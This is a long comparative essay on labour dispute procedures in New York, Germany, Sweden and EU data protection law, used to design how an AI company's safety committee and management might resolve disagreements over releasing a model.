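Critics of interest arbitration predicted a chilling effect, in which the parties concede less in negotiation because they expect an outsider to split the difference. If management wants no delay, the committee wants 60 days and the arbitrator always picks the midpoint, the release is delayed 30 days. The committee could get 60 days by asking for 120. Management has the same reason to concede nothing before the hearing. Researchers look for this effect by comparing how often negotiations reach an impasse, and how often mediators settle them, with and without arbitration.

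Early results from New York pointed to a modest chilling effect. A Cornell study that Anderson and colleagues summarise compared the last contract round under fact-finding with the first under arbitration. The share of negotiations reaching an impasse rose from 48 to 76 percent for police and from 52 to 58 percent for firefighters. But impasses also became more common among teachers, from 56 percent in 1972 to 66 percent in 1975. After allowing for other causes, the researchers estimated that the new law raised the probability of an impasse by about 16 percent. The increase came from small and medium-sized upstate cities that had rarely used the procedures before.

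Anderson and colleagues suggest that some unions in these cities had real bargaining power for the first time. A safety committee that had always given in to the chief executive might likewise object more often once it could appeal to someone. More disputes would then be a sign that the rule was working.

### Does using arbitration lead to more of it?

The critics also predicted what the labour literature calls the "narcotic effect", in which parties who have used an outside decision-maker once become more likely to do so again. Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider tested for it in 1978 with the bargaining histories of New York's police and firefighters. Their 1981 paper, *Estimating the Narcotic Effect*, restates their finding that the share of negotiations reaching an impasse rose from 41 percent in the first round of bargaining to 47, 59, 61 and 65 percent in the next four. Buffalo, the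 largest city in the sample, reached an impasse every time.

Units that had reached an impasse before were also more likely to reach another. According to Anderson and colleagues, 80 percent of the units that had reached an impasse in both of the first two rounds did so again in the third, compared with 40 percent of those that had settled both times. Most of these rounds took place before 1974, when the process ended with a recommendation and a legislative hearing. The pattern therefore does not depend on binding decisions, and a company that only asked an outsider for advice might see it too.

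Butler and Ehrenberg objected that repeated use does not prove dependence, because some cities and unions may get on badly. Suppose half of all pairs reach an impasse 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time, whatever happened before. Of the pairs that had an impasse last time, 68 percent will have one this time, compared with 32 percent of those that settled, even though earlier impasses have no effect on later ones.

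In one test, Butler and Ehrenberg (1981), in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*, looked at the order of events. If a pair's chance of an impasse never changes, "impasse, impasse, settlement" is as likely as "settlement, impasse, impasse". If using the procedure encourages more use, the second order should be more common. In the later rounds, they found the first order 23 times and the second 7 times. They concluded that a dependence effect existed in the early years and then reversed.

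Kochan and Baderschneider repeated the test on a larger set of histories and counted 11 cases of the first order and 10 of the second, which does not show a reversal. They also objected that the method ignores pairs that always or never reach an impasse, and so leaves out cases like Buffalo, which worry policymakers most. The disagreement was partly about definitions, since Kochan and Baderschneider meant any heavy, repeated use of the procedure, while Butler and Ehrenberg meant only the part that past use causes. The narrower definition suits a company deciding whether to create a procedure, because it needs to know whether the procedure itself would produce more deadlocks.

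Later work mostly found the effect to be temporary or weak. Chelius and Extejt (1985), in *The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures*, refined the test, added data from Iowa, Indiana and Pennsylvania, and found the effect disappeared after the first years of bargaining under a new law. Currie and Farber, in *Is Arbitration Addictive?*, found no dependence in a laboratory bargaining experiment and only weak evidence of it among teachers in British Columbia. An AI company would still have to get through those first years, and with a few releases a year, it might take a long time to gain the experience that New York's cities and unions had.

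### Three decades later

Kochan and colleagues compared the first three years of arbitration with the period from 1995 to 2007, using state records and archived contracts from outside New York City.

| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Police negotiations that reached an impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police contracts set by an award | 31% | 9% |
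| Firefighter contracts set by an award | 26% | 7% |
| Impasses settled without an award | 70% | 78% police, 71% firefighters |

These figures are strong evidence against a lasting dependence effect, and the last row shows no sign of a growing chilling effect. But the later percentages are partly estimates, because no agency recorded how many contracts came up for negotiation. The researchers assumed that a third of the bargaining units negotiated each year. Buffalo remained an exception and needed arbitration for nearly every contract.

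Kochan and colleagues argue that the parties learned not to expect big wins, since arbitrators relied on comparisons with other settlements. Police raises averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 percent whether the parties negotiated them or a panel imposed them. Arbitrators were also reluctant to make major changes, such as restructuring health insurance, and left those to the parties. An arbitrator in a release dispute would have few earlier settlements to compare, and would probably look instead at what competitors had released. That could pull every company towards the standards of the least careful one.

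The procedure also became much slower. In 1976, awards came an average of 300 days after the old contract expired. Police awards between 2001 and 2006 came an average of 790 days after. Because most awards could cover only two years, many set terms for a period that had already ended. The delay may explain some of the fall in arbitration, since settling is more attractive when an award takes two years.

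Most of the people interviewed blamed the default outcome. Under a rule called the Triborough doctrine, an employer must keep to the old contract until there is a new one, so officers keep their pay and benefits however long the dispute lasts. They also receive back pay when the award arrives. The doctrine dates from 1972, but Kochan and colleagues think the parties took several rounds of bargaining to understand its effects. Holding back a disputed model would make delay similarly comfortable for the safety committee, which is one more reason to give the hold an end date.

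### Choosing one side's proposal whole

In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration to counter the chilling effect. Each side submits a final proposal, and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it. An extreme proposal is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to look more reasonable than the other. Stevens expected this to bring the offers closer until the parties settled by themselves.

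The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose the arbitrator will pick whichever proposal is closer to the delay he or she thinks is right, and both sides believe that delay is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 60 days. The committee proposes 60 days.

| Management proposes | Chance the arbitrator picks it | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 25% | 45 days |
| 10 days | 38% | 41 days |
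| 20 days | 50% | 40 days |
| 30 days | 63% | 41 days |

Management does best by raising its offer from 0 to 20 days. The committee should then stay at 60, because asking for 90 would cut the average delay from 40 days to 29. Exaggerating therefore backfires under this rule, but the offers remain 40 days apart. They would come closer only if both sides could better predict the arbitrator's view. People who dislike gambling still have a reason to settle, because they should prefer a certain 40 days to an even chance of 20 or 60.

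Massachusetts adopted final-offer arbitration for police and firefighters in 1974. Lipsky and Barocci (1977), in *Final-Offer Arbitration and Public-Safety Employees*, found that the share of negotiations reaching an impasse rose from 28 percent in the last year before the law to 54 percent in the first year under it, then fell to 42 percent. Only about 7 percent of negotiations in the first two years under the law ended in an arbitration award. A recession also made agreement harder, so the law probably caused only part of the rise in impasses.

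The comparison of six states gives Stevens more support. Awards ended 7 percent of negotiations in Iowa and Massachusetts and between 10 and 16 percent in Wisconsin and Michigan. All four states used some form of final-offer arbitration. In New York and Pennsylvania, where arbitrators could write their own terms, awards ended about 30 percent. But New York's rate later fell to between 7 and 9 percent without a switch to final-offer arbitration, so the type of arbitration probably explains less of the gap than it first seemed to.

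The laboratory evidence is less favourable to final-offer arbitration. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) had people bargain under different arbitration rules while keeping the arbitrators' underlying views of a fair award the same. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. Disputes were rarer when a conventional award was harder to predict, which suggests that uncertainty encourages settlement, whichever rule creates it.

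### Final offers for a model release

In the hypothetical dispute, the committee and management would each submit a complete set of release conditions, and the arbitrator would pick one of the two sets. The committee might propose 60 days of safeguards work, a test by outside attackers and a month in which only vetted customers have access. Management might propose 20 days of work, immediate access for vetted customers and a public release once the filters pass an agreed test.

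Having an arbitrator choose between the two sides' proposals could work well when the dispute is about how much caution is enough. Several answers are acceptable in such a dispute, and choosing a slightly worse one causes some delay or adds a small risk. The arbitrator doesn't have to design a testing programme, and each side has to turn its objections into specific conditions. Management has a reason to offer real safeguards, since a proposal to release immediately would probably lose.

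Final-offer arbitration works badly when the question is whether the model could help someone kill thousands of people. A committee that believes no release is safe must either submit a refusal, which may look extreme, or propose conditions it considers inadequate. The arbitrator might also think there is a 30 percent chance that the committee is right. Management would then win if the arbitrator rules for whichever side is probably right, even though a 30 percent chance of catastrophe is an overwhelming reason to hold the model.

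A package can also contain what Lipsky and Barocci call a "sleeper" issue, an unacceptable demand inside an otherwise reasonable offer. Management could combine excellent monitoring with publication of the model's weights, and the arbitrator could not reject publication alone. Letting the arbitrator choose issue by issue, as Iowa and Michigan did, would solve this, but some conditions make sense only together. In 1977 Massachusetts allowed arbitrators to choose the fact-finder's recommendation instead of either offer. A company could similarly let an independent tester write a third package. It should also use a separate process to decide whether the model may be released at all, and use final offers only for the conditions.

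### Bargaining for people outside the room

Unions and employers mostly bargain over their own interests. If a police union accepts a smaller raise in return for better pensions, its members bear the cost and can vote their leaders out. But if a safety committee accepts 20 days instead of 60 in return for more testing staff, the extra risk falls on people who never agreed to the trade and probably never hear of it. New York's statute requires arbitrators to consider the public's interest and welfare, but in practice they depend heavily on the evidence the two sides bring.

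This also changes what a low arbitration rate means. Labour researchers reasonably treat a voluntary settlement as a success because the people bound by it have accepted it, at least through their representatives. But a safety committee that settles every dispute with management may have negotiated good safeguards, or it may have given away protection that belonged to others. For anyone else to know which happened, the company would have to publish each side's opening position and the final terms, or show them to an outside reviewer.

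## German conciliation boards between employers and works councils

German law has a procedure for deadlocks between a company's management and its works council, which the employees of a workplace elect every four years. The employer needs the council's agreement on matters such as working hours, and if the two sides cannot agree, either can call in a conciliation board (*Einigungsstelle*). Each side fills the same number of seats, and an impartial chair breaks ties. New York's panels have a similar make-up, but they settle disputes between a city and its police union, which are separate organisations. A works council and an employer belong to the same company, as a safety committee and management do, and have to keep working together after the decision.

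Works councils are also better protected from management than most safety committees. Employees elect the members, so management cannot replace them, and the law forbids anyone to obstruct them or to penalise or favour them because of their role. The same protection covers members of conciliation boards.

### How a board forms and votes

Section 76 of the *Works Constitution Act* (Federal Ministry of Justice, 2001, official English translation) sets out the basic rules. The two sides must first try to settle the matter themselves. If that fails, one side writes to the other and proposes a chair and the number of assessors (board members) each side will appoint. *Die Einigungsstelle* (Grüninger, 2019), a guide for works councils from a union-linked advice centre, gives two assessors per side as the usual number, with one for simple disputes and three or more for complex ones.

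Each side may pick whomever it likes as assessors, including lawyers, union officials and outside experts. Koch explains in *Die Einigungsstelle nach dem BetrVG* that the other side has no right to reject an assessor as biased, because only the chair has to be impartial.

If the two sides cannot agree on a chair or on the number of assessors, the labour court decides. Under section 100 of the Labour Courts Act, it can call a hearing at 48 hours' notice and should deliver its order within two weeks. The judge does not look into the dispute itself and can refuse to set up a board only if the matter is obviously outside the board's remit.

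The chair is nearly always a lawyer, usually a labour judge who does this work privately alongside the court job. A judge cannot chair a board whose decision could later come before them in court.

Boards usually meet at the workplace. The chair hears both sides, often talks to them separately, and tries to bring them to a compromise. If that fails, each side's assessors vote while the chair abstains. If they tie, the board resumes discussion and votes again with the chair included. A board with two assessors per side might split two to two in the first vote and three to two in the second. The first vote gives the two sides one more chance to find a majority without the chair. If one side boycotts the board, the chair and the members who attend can decide without it.

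The chair has more influence than a single vote would usually give. Suppose a company used such a board to settle a dispute over safeguards work. The committee's assessors want 60 days, management's want 20, and the chair thinks 35 is right. The chair cannot impose 35 days alone, but if those two proposals were the only options, the chair would choose 20 because it is closer to 35. The committee's assessors therefore do better by voting for 35 days, which then passes. Unlike in final-offer arbitration, the sides can keep changing their proposals until the vote.

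### Fair discretion, court review and costs

The board must decide according to fair discretion (*billiges Ermessen*), giving due weight to the interests of the workplace and of the employees concerned. Like a New York panel, it can write its own terms, and it does not have to find that one side was right.

Either side then has two weeks to ask the labour court to find that the board overstepped its discretion, according to the German text of the statute reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe. The court does not consider whether it would have chosen different terms. It can declare the decision invalid but cannot write a replacement, Koch notes, so a successful challenge may leave the dispute unresolved. If only part of the decision is invalid, the rest can stand as long as it still makes sense.

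If the board decides something on which the works council has no right to a say, either side can challenge the decision at any time, according to Haufe. A company copying the procedure for AI model releases would want to define the board's remit carefully, because an argument about the board's authority could reopen a dispute months after everyone thought it was over.

Under section 76a, the employer pays all the board's costs. The chair and outside assessors receive a fee, but assessors who work at the company do not. The labour ministry may set maximum fees by regulation. In 1992, the Federal Labour Court accepted that without such a regulation, an outside assessor can generally charge seven tenths of the chair's fee. At that rate, if the chair charges €10,000 and the works council appoints a lawyer and a technical specialist from outside, the employer pays €24,000 for the three of them,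 in addition to its own advisers.

Heidemann (2013), in *Wenn sich der Weg in die Einigungsstelle oder zum Arbeitsgericht nicht vermeiden lässt*, a guide published by the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, advises works councils that they can bargain harder when the law provides for a binding decision, because employers like to avoid the cost of a board. A board's fees would hardly affect an AI developer's decision about a major release. But the rule that the employer pays would still help the developer's safety committee, which could appoint a lawyer and an independent biosecurity expert without asking management for a budget.

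### What the employer may do in the meantime

Section 87 lists the matters on which the employer needs the works council's agreement, including working hours, overtime, holiday schedules and workplace health rules. If the two sides do not agree, the board's decision replaces the missing agreement. Until then the employer may not act alone.

Two rulings by the Federal Labour Court made this default enforceable. In 1991 the court confirmed that if an employer bypasses the works council, measures that burden employees have no legal effect on them. It wanted to stop employers from avoiding the works council by making arrangements with individual employees. In 1994 it held that a works council can get a court order to stop a measure that violates its rights under section 87, even if the violation is not gross. The statute also provides fines for gross violations, but only up to €10,000 each.

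Koch's lecture opens with an employer who wants the head of sales to work an extra hour every Wednesday in June. The works council refuses, arguing that the overtime is unnecessary and that the deputy could do it. The employer can call a conciliation board, but if the board takes six weeks to form, June is over and the works council has won without a decision. This kind of dispute, over a temporary measure, is the German equivalent of a dispute over a 60-day delay.

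When a works agreement already exists, either side can normally end it with three months' notice, but on matters the board can decide, the old terms continue until a new agreement replaces them. Delay then favours whichever side prefers the old terms, which can be the employer. For a new measure, delay favours the works council, because the measure cannot take effect until the two sides agree or the board decides.

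### Software that can monitor staff

Section 87(1) no. 6 requires the works council's agreement before an employer introduces or uses "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed" to cover any system capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Much ordinary office software therefore falls under the rule.

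Suppose an insurance company wants call-centre software that records every call and uses AI to score the employee who took it. The company must tell the works council about the plan in good time and discuss the effects on staff. The works council wants no individual scores and wants recordings deleted after 30 days. The company wants managers to see each person's scores for a year. The talks fail on 1 March. The two sides agree on a labour judge to chair the conciliation board, but the judge is not free until late April.

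The software stays off. At the first meeting, the company's technicians demonstrate what it can record. A data protection expert, one of the works council's assessors, points out that supervisors could work out individual scores from the reports on very small teams. The chair proposes limiting reports to teams of at least eight people, using individual scores only for training and only if the employee agrees, and deleting the data after 90 days. If the chair and the works council's two assessors outvote the employer's assessors, the proposal becomes binding. The employer must carry it out, and its terms apply directly to every employee in the workplace.

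The works council's right covers the introduction of the software as well as its use, so a board could refuse the software altogether. In practice, disputes are mostly about conditions, such as who sees the data and for how long. A dispute over a leaky pathogen filter might well become a similar argument about conditions, once both sides accept that the company will eventually release the model.

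Works councils can bring in outside experts if they show that they need them. Since 2021, section 80(3) has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The works council must still agree on the details with the employer, so the two can argue over the choice of expert and the fee. They can avoid repeating that argument by agreeing on a permanent expert. A safety committee of part-time directors, like OpenAI's, would benefit from a similar right.

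A Hamburg case shows that the way a system is set up can put it outside the works council's rights. The employer let staff use ChatGPT as a work tool and issued guidelines, but did not install the program on its own systems. Employees reached it through a web browser with private accounts. The works council for the corporate group asked the court to order the employer to block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines.

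On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's request to stop employees using ChatGPT. The court found no monitoring under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, because the employer could not see who had used ChatGPT, when or for what. OpenAI might record this data, but the employer had no access to it. An existing agreement already covered the browser employees used to reach ChatGPT. The court also held that the employer's guidelines on using AI concerned how people did their work, on which the works council has no veto.

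The ruling is sensible on its facts, since the rule exists to protect employees from surveillance by their employer. But it lets an employer avoid the veto by choosing a particular set-up. A safety committee with a veto over "releases" could face the same problem if management called a launch a research preview or offered the model only through a partner's product. The committee's rules would have to define a release by who gains access to the model and what they can do with it.

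### How often companies use boards

Employers and works councils seldom use conciliation boards, although either side can start the procedure. Böckler Impuls (2014), the Hans Böckler Foundation's newsletter, summarises surveys of works councils at more than 1,000 private companies. In autumn 2007, 11 percent said they had called in a board at least once in the previous two years. In spring 2010, after a severe recession, 9.6 percent said the same.

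Martin Behrens, the sociologist who analysed the surveys, tested whether the recession had discouraged works councils from using the boards, since they might have expected the neutral chair to side with an employer whose profits were falling. In that case, use should have dropped most in the companies the recession hit, but it rose slightly there, from 8.6 to 9.2 percent, and fell from 13.5 to 10 percent in the companies it spared. The share of works councils reporting that management often ignored their rights also fell, so Behrens concluded that there was less to fight about. Two surveys are not much evidence, but they are mildly reassuring for a safety committee that might have to object while its company is under commercial pressure.

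How often companies use conciliation boards depends heavily on how the two sides behave. Fulda and Lesch surveyed personnel managers for an employer-funded institute (*Partizipationsformen und Konfliktmanagement im Betrieb*, 2023). Of the companies whose works councils made full use of their legal rights, 15.9 percent had settled a conflict through a board in the previous two years, compared with 2.8 percent of those with more restrained works councils. The first group also went to court more often, and 22.7 percent still had unresolved conflicts, compared with 12.1 percent of the second group.

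Fulda and Lesch leave open whether assertive works councils cause the conflicts or respond to them. Behrens (2007), in *Conflict, arbitration, and dispute resolution in the German workplace*, found that works councils use boards more often where management is hostile, which supports the second explanation. He saw "little evidence for an excessive use" and recommended strengthening the boards. His institute belongs to the Hans Böckler Foundation, but the figures from the employers' institute also suggest that most companies rarely need a board. Neither set of figures seems to show companies across the economy becoming dependent on boards, though neither follows individual companies long enough to rule that out.

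Most disputes that reach a board end without a vote. Heidemann writes that the great majority of proceedings end in a compromise, and Grüninger also describes this as the normal outcome, but neither gives a percentage. Both have practical experience of the procedure from the employees' side. Fulda and Lesch cite a survey from 2000 that covered workplace conflicts more broadly. Nearly 400 works councils, personnel managers and employers reported that 98 percent of their conflicts were settled within the workplace and only 2 percent went to a board or a court.

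### Delay and the standing board

Boards often start slowly, despite the labour court's two-week target. Grüninger warns that six weeks can easily pass while a court settles the preliminary questions, and Heidemann puts the wait for a final order at up to two months if one side appeals. The chair then has to find a date, and tries to find one that suits every assessor. Grüninger calls the chairs' full diaries the real bottleneck. Some courts also restrict their judges' outside work, and in Cologne and Hamm a judge can generally chair no more than two boards at once.

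Heidemann complains that employers often use the appointment proceedings to gain time, usually by refusing the proposed chair. Grüninger describes a rarer tactic, in which the losing side waits until the talks are nearly over and then disputes the board's power to decide.

*Streit um die Einsetzung einer Einigungsstelle zur Arbeitszeit* (2021), a decision of Munich's regional labour court (LArbG München), shows how long it can take to set up a conciliation board. A works council had cancelled an agreement on working hours and exchanged drafts with the employer. It declared the talks failed on 2 June 2021. The labour court appointed the works council's candidate as chair on 13 September. The employer appealed, and on 13 December the regional court confirmed the board but appointed a different chair. The board could begin its work only then, more than six months after the talks failed.

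The employer complained that the two sides had never sat down to negotiate, although it had offered several times. It argued that if one side's belief that talks were hopeless was enough, anyone could call in a board at once and ignore the duty to negotiate seriously. The court replied that it lets each side judge whether talks are hopeless, unless that judgement is obviously unfounded, because otherwise an unwilling party could use clever tactics to block the board for a long time. It also noted that the employer had offered a single hour for a first meeting.

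The court also changed how it appoints chairs. It used to expect good reasons for rejecting the applicant's candidate, but now considers itself free to appoint a third person even if the other side objects without giving reasons. This removes the advantage of applying first with a favourite candidate, but does not make the procedure faster.

German law lets the two sides avoid a slow set-up by agreeing in advance on a standing board, with a chair and assessors for all future disputes (section 76(1)). Heidemann reports that hardly any companies have one. People chosen in advance may not understand the problem that comes up, since a dispute about shift patterns needs different assessors from one about software. There may also be too many or too few assessors, and some members will be on holiday when a dispute begins, although the two sides can name substitutes.

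These objections are weaker for an AI developer. A release board would deal with the same kind of question repeatedly, so the company could choose members suited to it. The company could also arrange their access in advance, as with a list of adjudicators, and keep two substitute chairs available. It could copy the rule in German law that board members must keep secret whatever the employer has expressly declared a business secret.

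A standing board solves only the problem of getting started. Grüninger thinks slow talks are an advantage because they give both sides time to withdraw, reconsider and return with a new offer. A company that needs a quick decision would have to give up some of that time, and might reach fewer settlements.

### Compensation for a plant closure, but no veto

The board is much weaker when a company wants to close a plant, move it or carry out mass layoffs. Sections 111 to 112a, which apply to companies with more than 20 employees eligible to vote for the works council, provide for two agreements. The reconciliation of interests covers whether, when and how the company makes the change. The social plan addresses the consequences for employees, for example through severance pay. Either side can take both to a conciliation board, but the board can impose only the social plan.

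| Matter | Who can call in the board | What the board can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours, monitoring software and other matters in section 87 | Either side | Binding terms |
| Severance pay and other compensation for a plant closure | Either side | Binding terms, with some exceptions |
| Whether, when and how the plant closes | Either side | Nothing |
| Staff training that the two sides have discussed under section 96 | Either side | Nothing |
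| Most other disputes | Both sides together | Terms that both sides accept |

The rule in the fourth row dates from the 2021 reform, which Markefke (2021) discusses in *Was bringt das Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz?*. The board can try to reconcile the two sides on training, but it cannot settle the matter by vote. If management won't compromise, the works council gets only a meeting.

An employer who closes a plant without seriously trying to reach a reconciliation of interests owes compensation to the employees who lose their jobs. In practice, the employer therefore has to go through the board first, which can delay the closure and give the works council leverage to negotiate a better social plan. But if the attempt fails, the company can still close the plant. The board must also make sure that the social plan's cost does not endanger the company's survival, and section 112a generally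 exempts companies in their first four years.

The reason is that the legislature left basic business decisions to the owners and the managers they appoint, and gave employees a say over the effects. Releasing a product is also a business decision. An AI developer's German works council could block the company from using its own model to monitor staff, but not from selling the same model to the public.

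Employees have a voice in business decisions through the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers of large German companies. Under the Co-determination Act of 1976, employees and shareholders each fill half the board's seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees. If a vote and its repeat are both tied, the chair gets an extra vote. The shareholders' representatives can choose the chair if the two sides disagree on one, so they win a deadlock if they stay united. Large coal and steel companies follow a 1951 law that typically gives each side five seats and adds an eleventh, neutral member. The other ten normally nominate this person, who needs at least three votes from each side. Both laws prevent permanent ties, but only the coal and steel law gives the deciding vote to someone both sides have accepted. Who appoints the tie-breaker therefore matters for a safety committee,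 because a chair whom management can choose alone would amount to an ordinary management override.

### What a release board would need that German law withholds

A conciliation board for AI releases would need power over whether to release a model. If a company copied the rules on plant closures, the board could order stricter filters, closer monitoring or a fund for people the model harms, but management could still release the model immediately. Those conditions could be valuable, but they would not settle whether the model is safe enough to release. Section 87 is a better template because management has to wait for the board's decision and the board can refuse the release.

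A release board would also need a different standard. German boards weigh the interests of the workplace against those of its employees, and both groups have assessors on the board. The rule for a release board would have to name public safety, as New York's statute names the public's interest, and the safety committee's assessors would have to argue for public safety.

If the question were whether a model could help someone cause mass deaths, a tie-breaking chair would have the same weakness as a final-offer arbitrator, because backing the side that is probably right is not cautious enough. The company could avoid this by telling the chair to vote for release only if satisfied that the remaining risk is small. An undecided chair would then leave the model on hold. Management would reasonably want a time limit on the hold, or a right to bring the case back with new test results.

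Expertise is a harder problem. German boards seldom call independent experts, and Grüninger advises works councils to appoint their own specialists as assessors, so boards tend to get their technical knowledge from people who have taken a side. This works tolerably well for shift plans, which an experienced labour judge understands. But a judge choosing between rival interpretations of a pathogen test might trust the more confident speaker.

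A release board could instead have three neutral members, one to run the meetings and two who can interpret the tests themselves. With two assessors from each side, the board would have seven members and need four votes to decide. The three neutral members would still need at least one assessor's vote, so the incentive to compromise would remain.

The German default depends on employees being able to refuse. An order to work overtime without the works council's agreement has no legal effect, so the employee can go home. A model release needs no such cooperation from the people it affects. If management released a model without the committee's agreement, the model would still be available and customers' contracts would probably be valid. The company would need another barrier, such as a release system that cannot make a model public until the committee or the board has entered its approval.

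## Referral to a regulator: safety stops in Sweden and the bodies that could rule on an AI model

In Sweden, when an employee halts dangerous work and the employer objects, a government inspector normally visits the same day or the next. A German conciliation board, by comparison, can take weeks to form. The Swedish procedure is a referral, in which a public authority decides a dispute on its merits. AI companies have no such procedure for model releases, although White House officials came close to deciding one in June 2026.

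### How a safety stop works

Swedish workplaces with at least five regular employees must have a safety representative. The local union nearly always appoints this person, usually for three years. Chapter 6, section 7 of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* lets a representative halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health if the employer will not correct the problem at once. The stop holds until the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) decides the matter. The representative is not liable for any damage the stop causes.

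Suppose the guard on a lathe is missing and the foreman wants to keep using the machine. According to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, the safety representative tells the employer that the work is suspended and why, and keeps a written record. If the employer agrees about the danger, it replaces the guard, and work resumes once the representative is satisfied, without anyone having to notify the authority.

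If the employer disagrees, it has to call the authority. An inspector normally comes the same day or the next, but sometimes settles the case by telephone. The inspector either prohibits the work or allows the employer to restart it immediately. Both sides can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks.

The default outcome favours the representative, but the decision comes so fast that the employer loses little. The employer, who suffers from any delay, also controls when the process starts, because it makes the call to the regulator. New York's police unions, by contrast, could wait comfortably under their old contracts.

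The Swedish paper workers' union, Pappers, publishes a form for safety stops, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024). On it, the safety representative describes the danger, the likely consequences if work continues and possible remedies, and records whether management was contacted before the stop and what it answered. An AI company's safety committee could use a similar form, so that whoever rules on the dispute has both positions in writing from the start.

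Lesser disputes go through section 6a. According to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Safety representatives*, a representative can ask the employer to fix a shortcoming, or to investigate it if the remedy is unclear. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the representative can ask the authority to rule. Work continues in the meantime, so the default favours the employer. Swedish law therefore has two defaults, depending on how serious the danger is.

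### How often employers contest a stop

The table combines figures from Arbetsmiljöverket's *Årsredovisning 2025* and the authority's report for 2020.

| Year | Stops that employers took to the authority | Inspections that followed | Written requests under section 6a | Inspections that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 67 | 38 | 464 | 352 |
| 2019 | 83 | 42 | 640 | 382 |
| 2020 | 171 | 110 | 661 | 509 |
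| 2021 | 103 | 62 | 606 | 367 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 | 485 | 322 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 | 523 | 338 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 | 424 | 375 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 | 469 | 387 |

In 2025, only about one contested stop reached the authority for every 860 safety representatives, based on the union-reported total of about 96,000 representatives in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). The table leaves out stops that employers accepted, so the total number of stops is higher.

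The pandemic doubled the number of contested stops, from 83 to 171 in 2020. Arbetsmiljöverket reported that 103 of the 171 cases concerned covid-19, and that more than 40 cases arrived in April and May, mainly about a shortage of respirators in health and social care. Cases from that sector rose from 16 to 69, and those from transport, mostly public transport, rose from 16 to 35. Without the pandemic cases, the total would have fallen to 68. Representatives were therefore responding to a new danger rather than simply becoming more willing to stop work.

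The rise in 2025 has no such obvious cause. Threats, violence and poor indoor environments were the most common reasons for stops that year.

The figures do not include the share of stops that the authority upheld, which would be the best test of whether representatives misuse the power. Many cases end without a decision because the authority first tries to get the two sides to agree. These cases might have involved a real danger that the employer then fixed, or an alarm that the representative withdrew. Fewer cases ended without a decision in 2020, since many pandemic disputes raised questions that only the authority could answer.

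The evidence about the representatives suggests that underuse is the larger risk. In focus groups that the authority commissioned in 2023 and 2024, blue-collar union participants said that fear of falling out with the boss and colleagues discouraged people from taking the role. They added that others may see a representative as a troublemaker, a serious worry for someone without a permanent job. The groups discussed the role in general, not safety stops, but a person with these worries would probably also hesitate to halt production. Members of an AI company's safety committee who work for the chief executive could have the same worries, and a lot of company stock to lose.

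### What makes a decision within a day possible

The Swedish authority handles contested stops with inspectors it already employs for other work. It carried out 28,531 inspections in 2025, or 110 per full-time inspector, which implies about 260 inspectors. Only 51 of the inspections followed contested stops. At the average of 10,183 kronor per inspection, those 51 cost about half a million kronor, although the authority notes that compulsory inspections take more work than others. A regulator for AI releases would handle a few disputes a year and would have to keep skilled testers available for them.

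Inspectors can also see many workplace dangers for themselves. In a 2025 campaign on machinery, they found lathes and pillar drills with exposed moving parts and banned their use until the employers had fixed them. When the authority inspected more than 1,400 workplaces by telephone in 2020 for risks of strain injury, it made demands on 45 percent of the employers, a lower share than usual. It said one possible reason was the difficulty of judging a workplace from a distance.

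An inspector can't tell whether an AI model's pathogen filter leaks by walking through the company's office. The inspector would have to attack the filter or trust the company's own test results, then judge whether the answers that got through could really help someone make a weapon. This is closer to answering a scientific question than to spotting a missing machine guard.

The pandemic produced a similar case. On 7 April 2020 the authority banned close contact with residents who had confirmed or suspected covid-19 at Serafen, a Stockholm care home, and backed the ban with a penalty of 100,000 kronor. The city appealed. According to JO, Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, the decision made it urgent to settle which protective measures the rules required. National recommendations on covid-19 care had changed only five days before the ban. The inspectors could act quickly, but this did not settle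 which measures were required while official guidance was still changing.

A stop also affects only one workplace. If an inspector wrongly bans work on the lathe, one firm loses a few days of production. A wrong decision on an AI model could keep a useful product from millions of customers or expose them all to a dangerous one.

The legal threshold would also need new wording. In the hypothetical dispute over the pathogen filters, the danger is serious but might not be immediate, because a user who got past the filters on launch day might still need months to make anything harmful. Under a literal reading of the Swedish test, this dispute could go through the written route, where the release goes ahead while the authority considers it. A rule for AI could instead give the committee an automatic stop whenever a release might cause severe harm that the company could not undo.

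### A slower referral under EU data protection law

Article 36 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets out a procedure for risks that nobody can see on site. A company that plans a risky use of personal data, such as large-scale monitoring of public places, must first write an impact assessment. If the assessment indicates a high risk that the company has not sufficiently reduced, the company must consult the national data protection authority before starting.

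If the authority believes the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can also ban the processing. It may add six weeks for a complex case, and it can pause either period while it waits for information. In the example, a referral on 1 March would bring an answer by 26 April, or by 7 June with the full extension. The 60 days of safeguards work would end on 30 April. If the authority used the full eight weeks, the referral would save management four days at most. With the full extension, the answer would come after the safeguards work had ended.

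A company that hears nothing from the authority for eight weeks can start, but at its own risk. The authority's silence isn't approval, because it can still intervene after the deadline.

Companies rarely use the procedure, partly because they decide for themselves whether a high risk remains. A company that finds one would usually add safeguards or change its plan before asking a regulator to look at it, and it has no duty to consult if it thinks its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive in the hypothetical case thinks the filters are good enough, so under a rule like Article 36 the dispute would never reach the authority.

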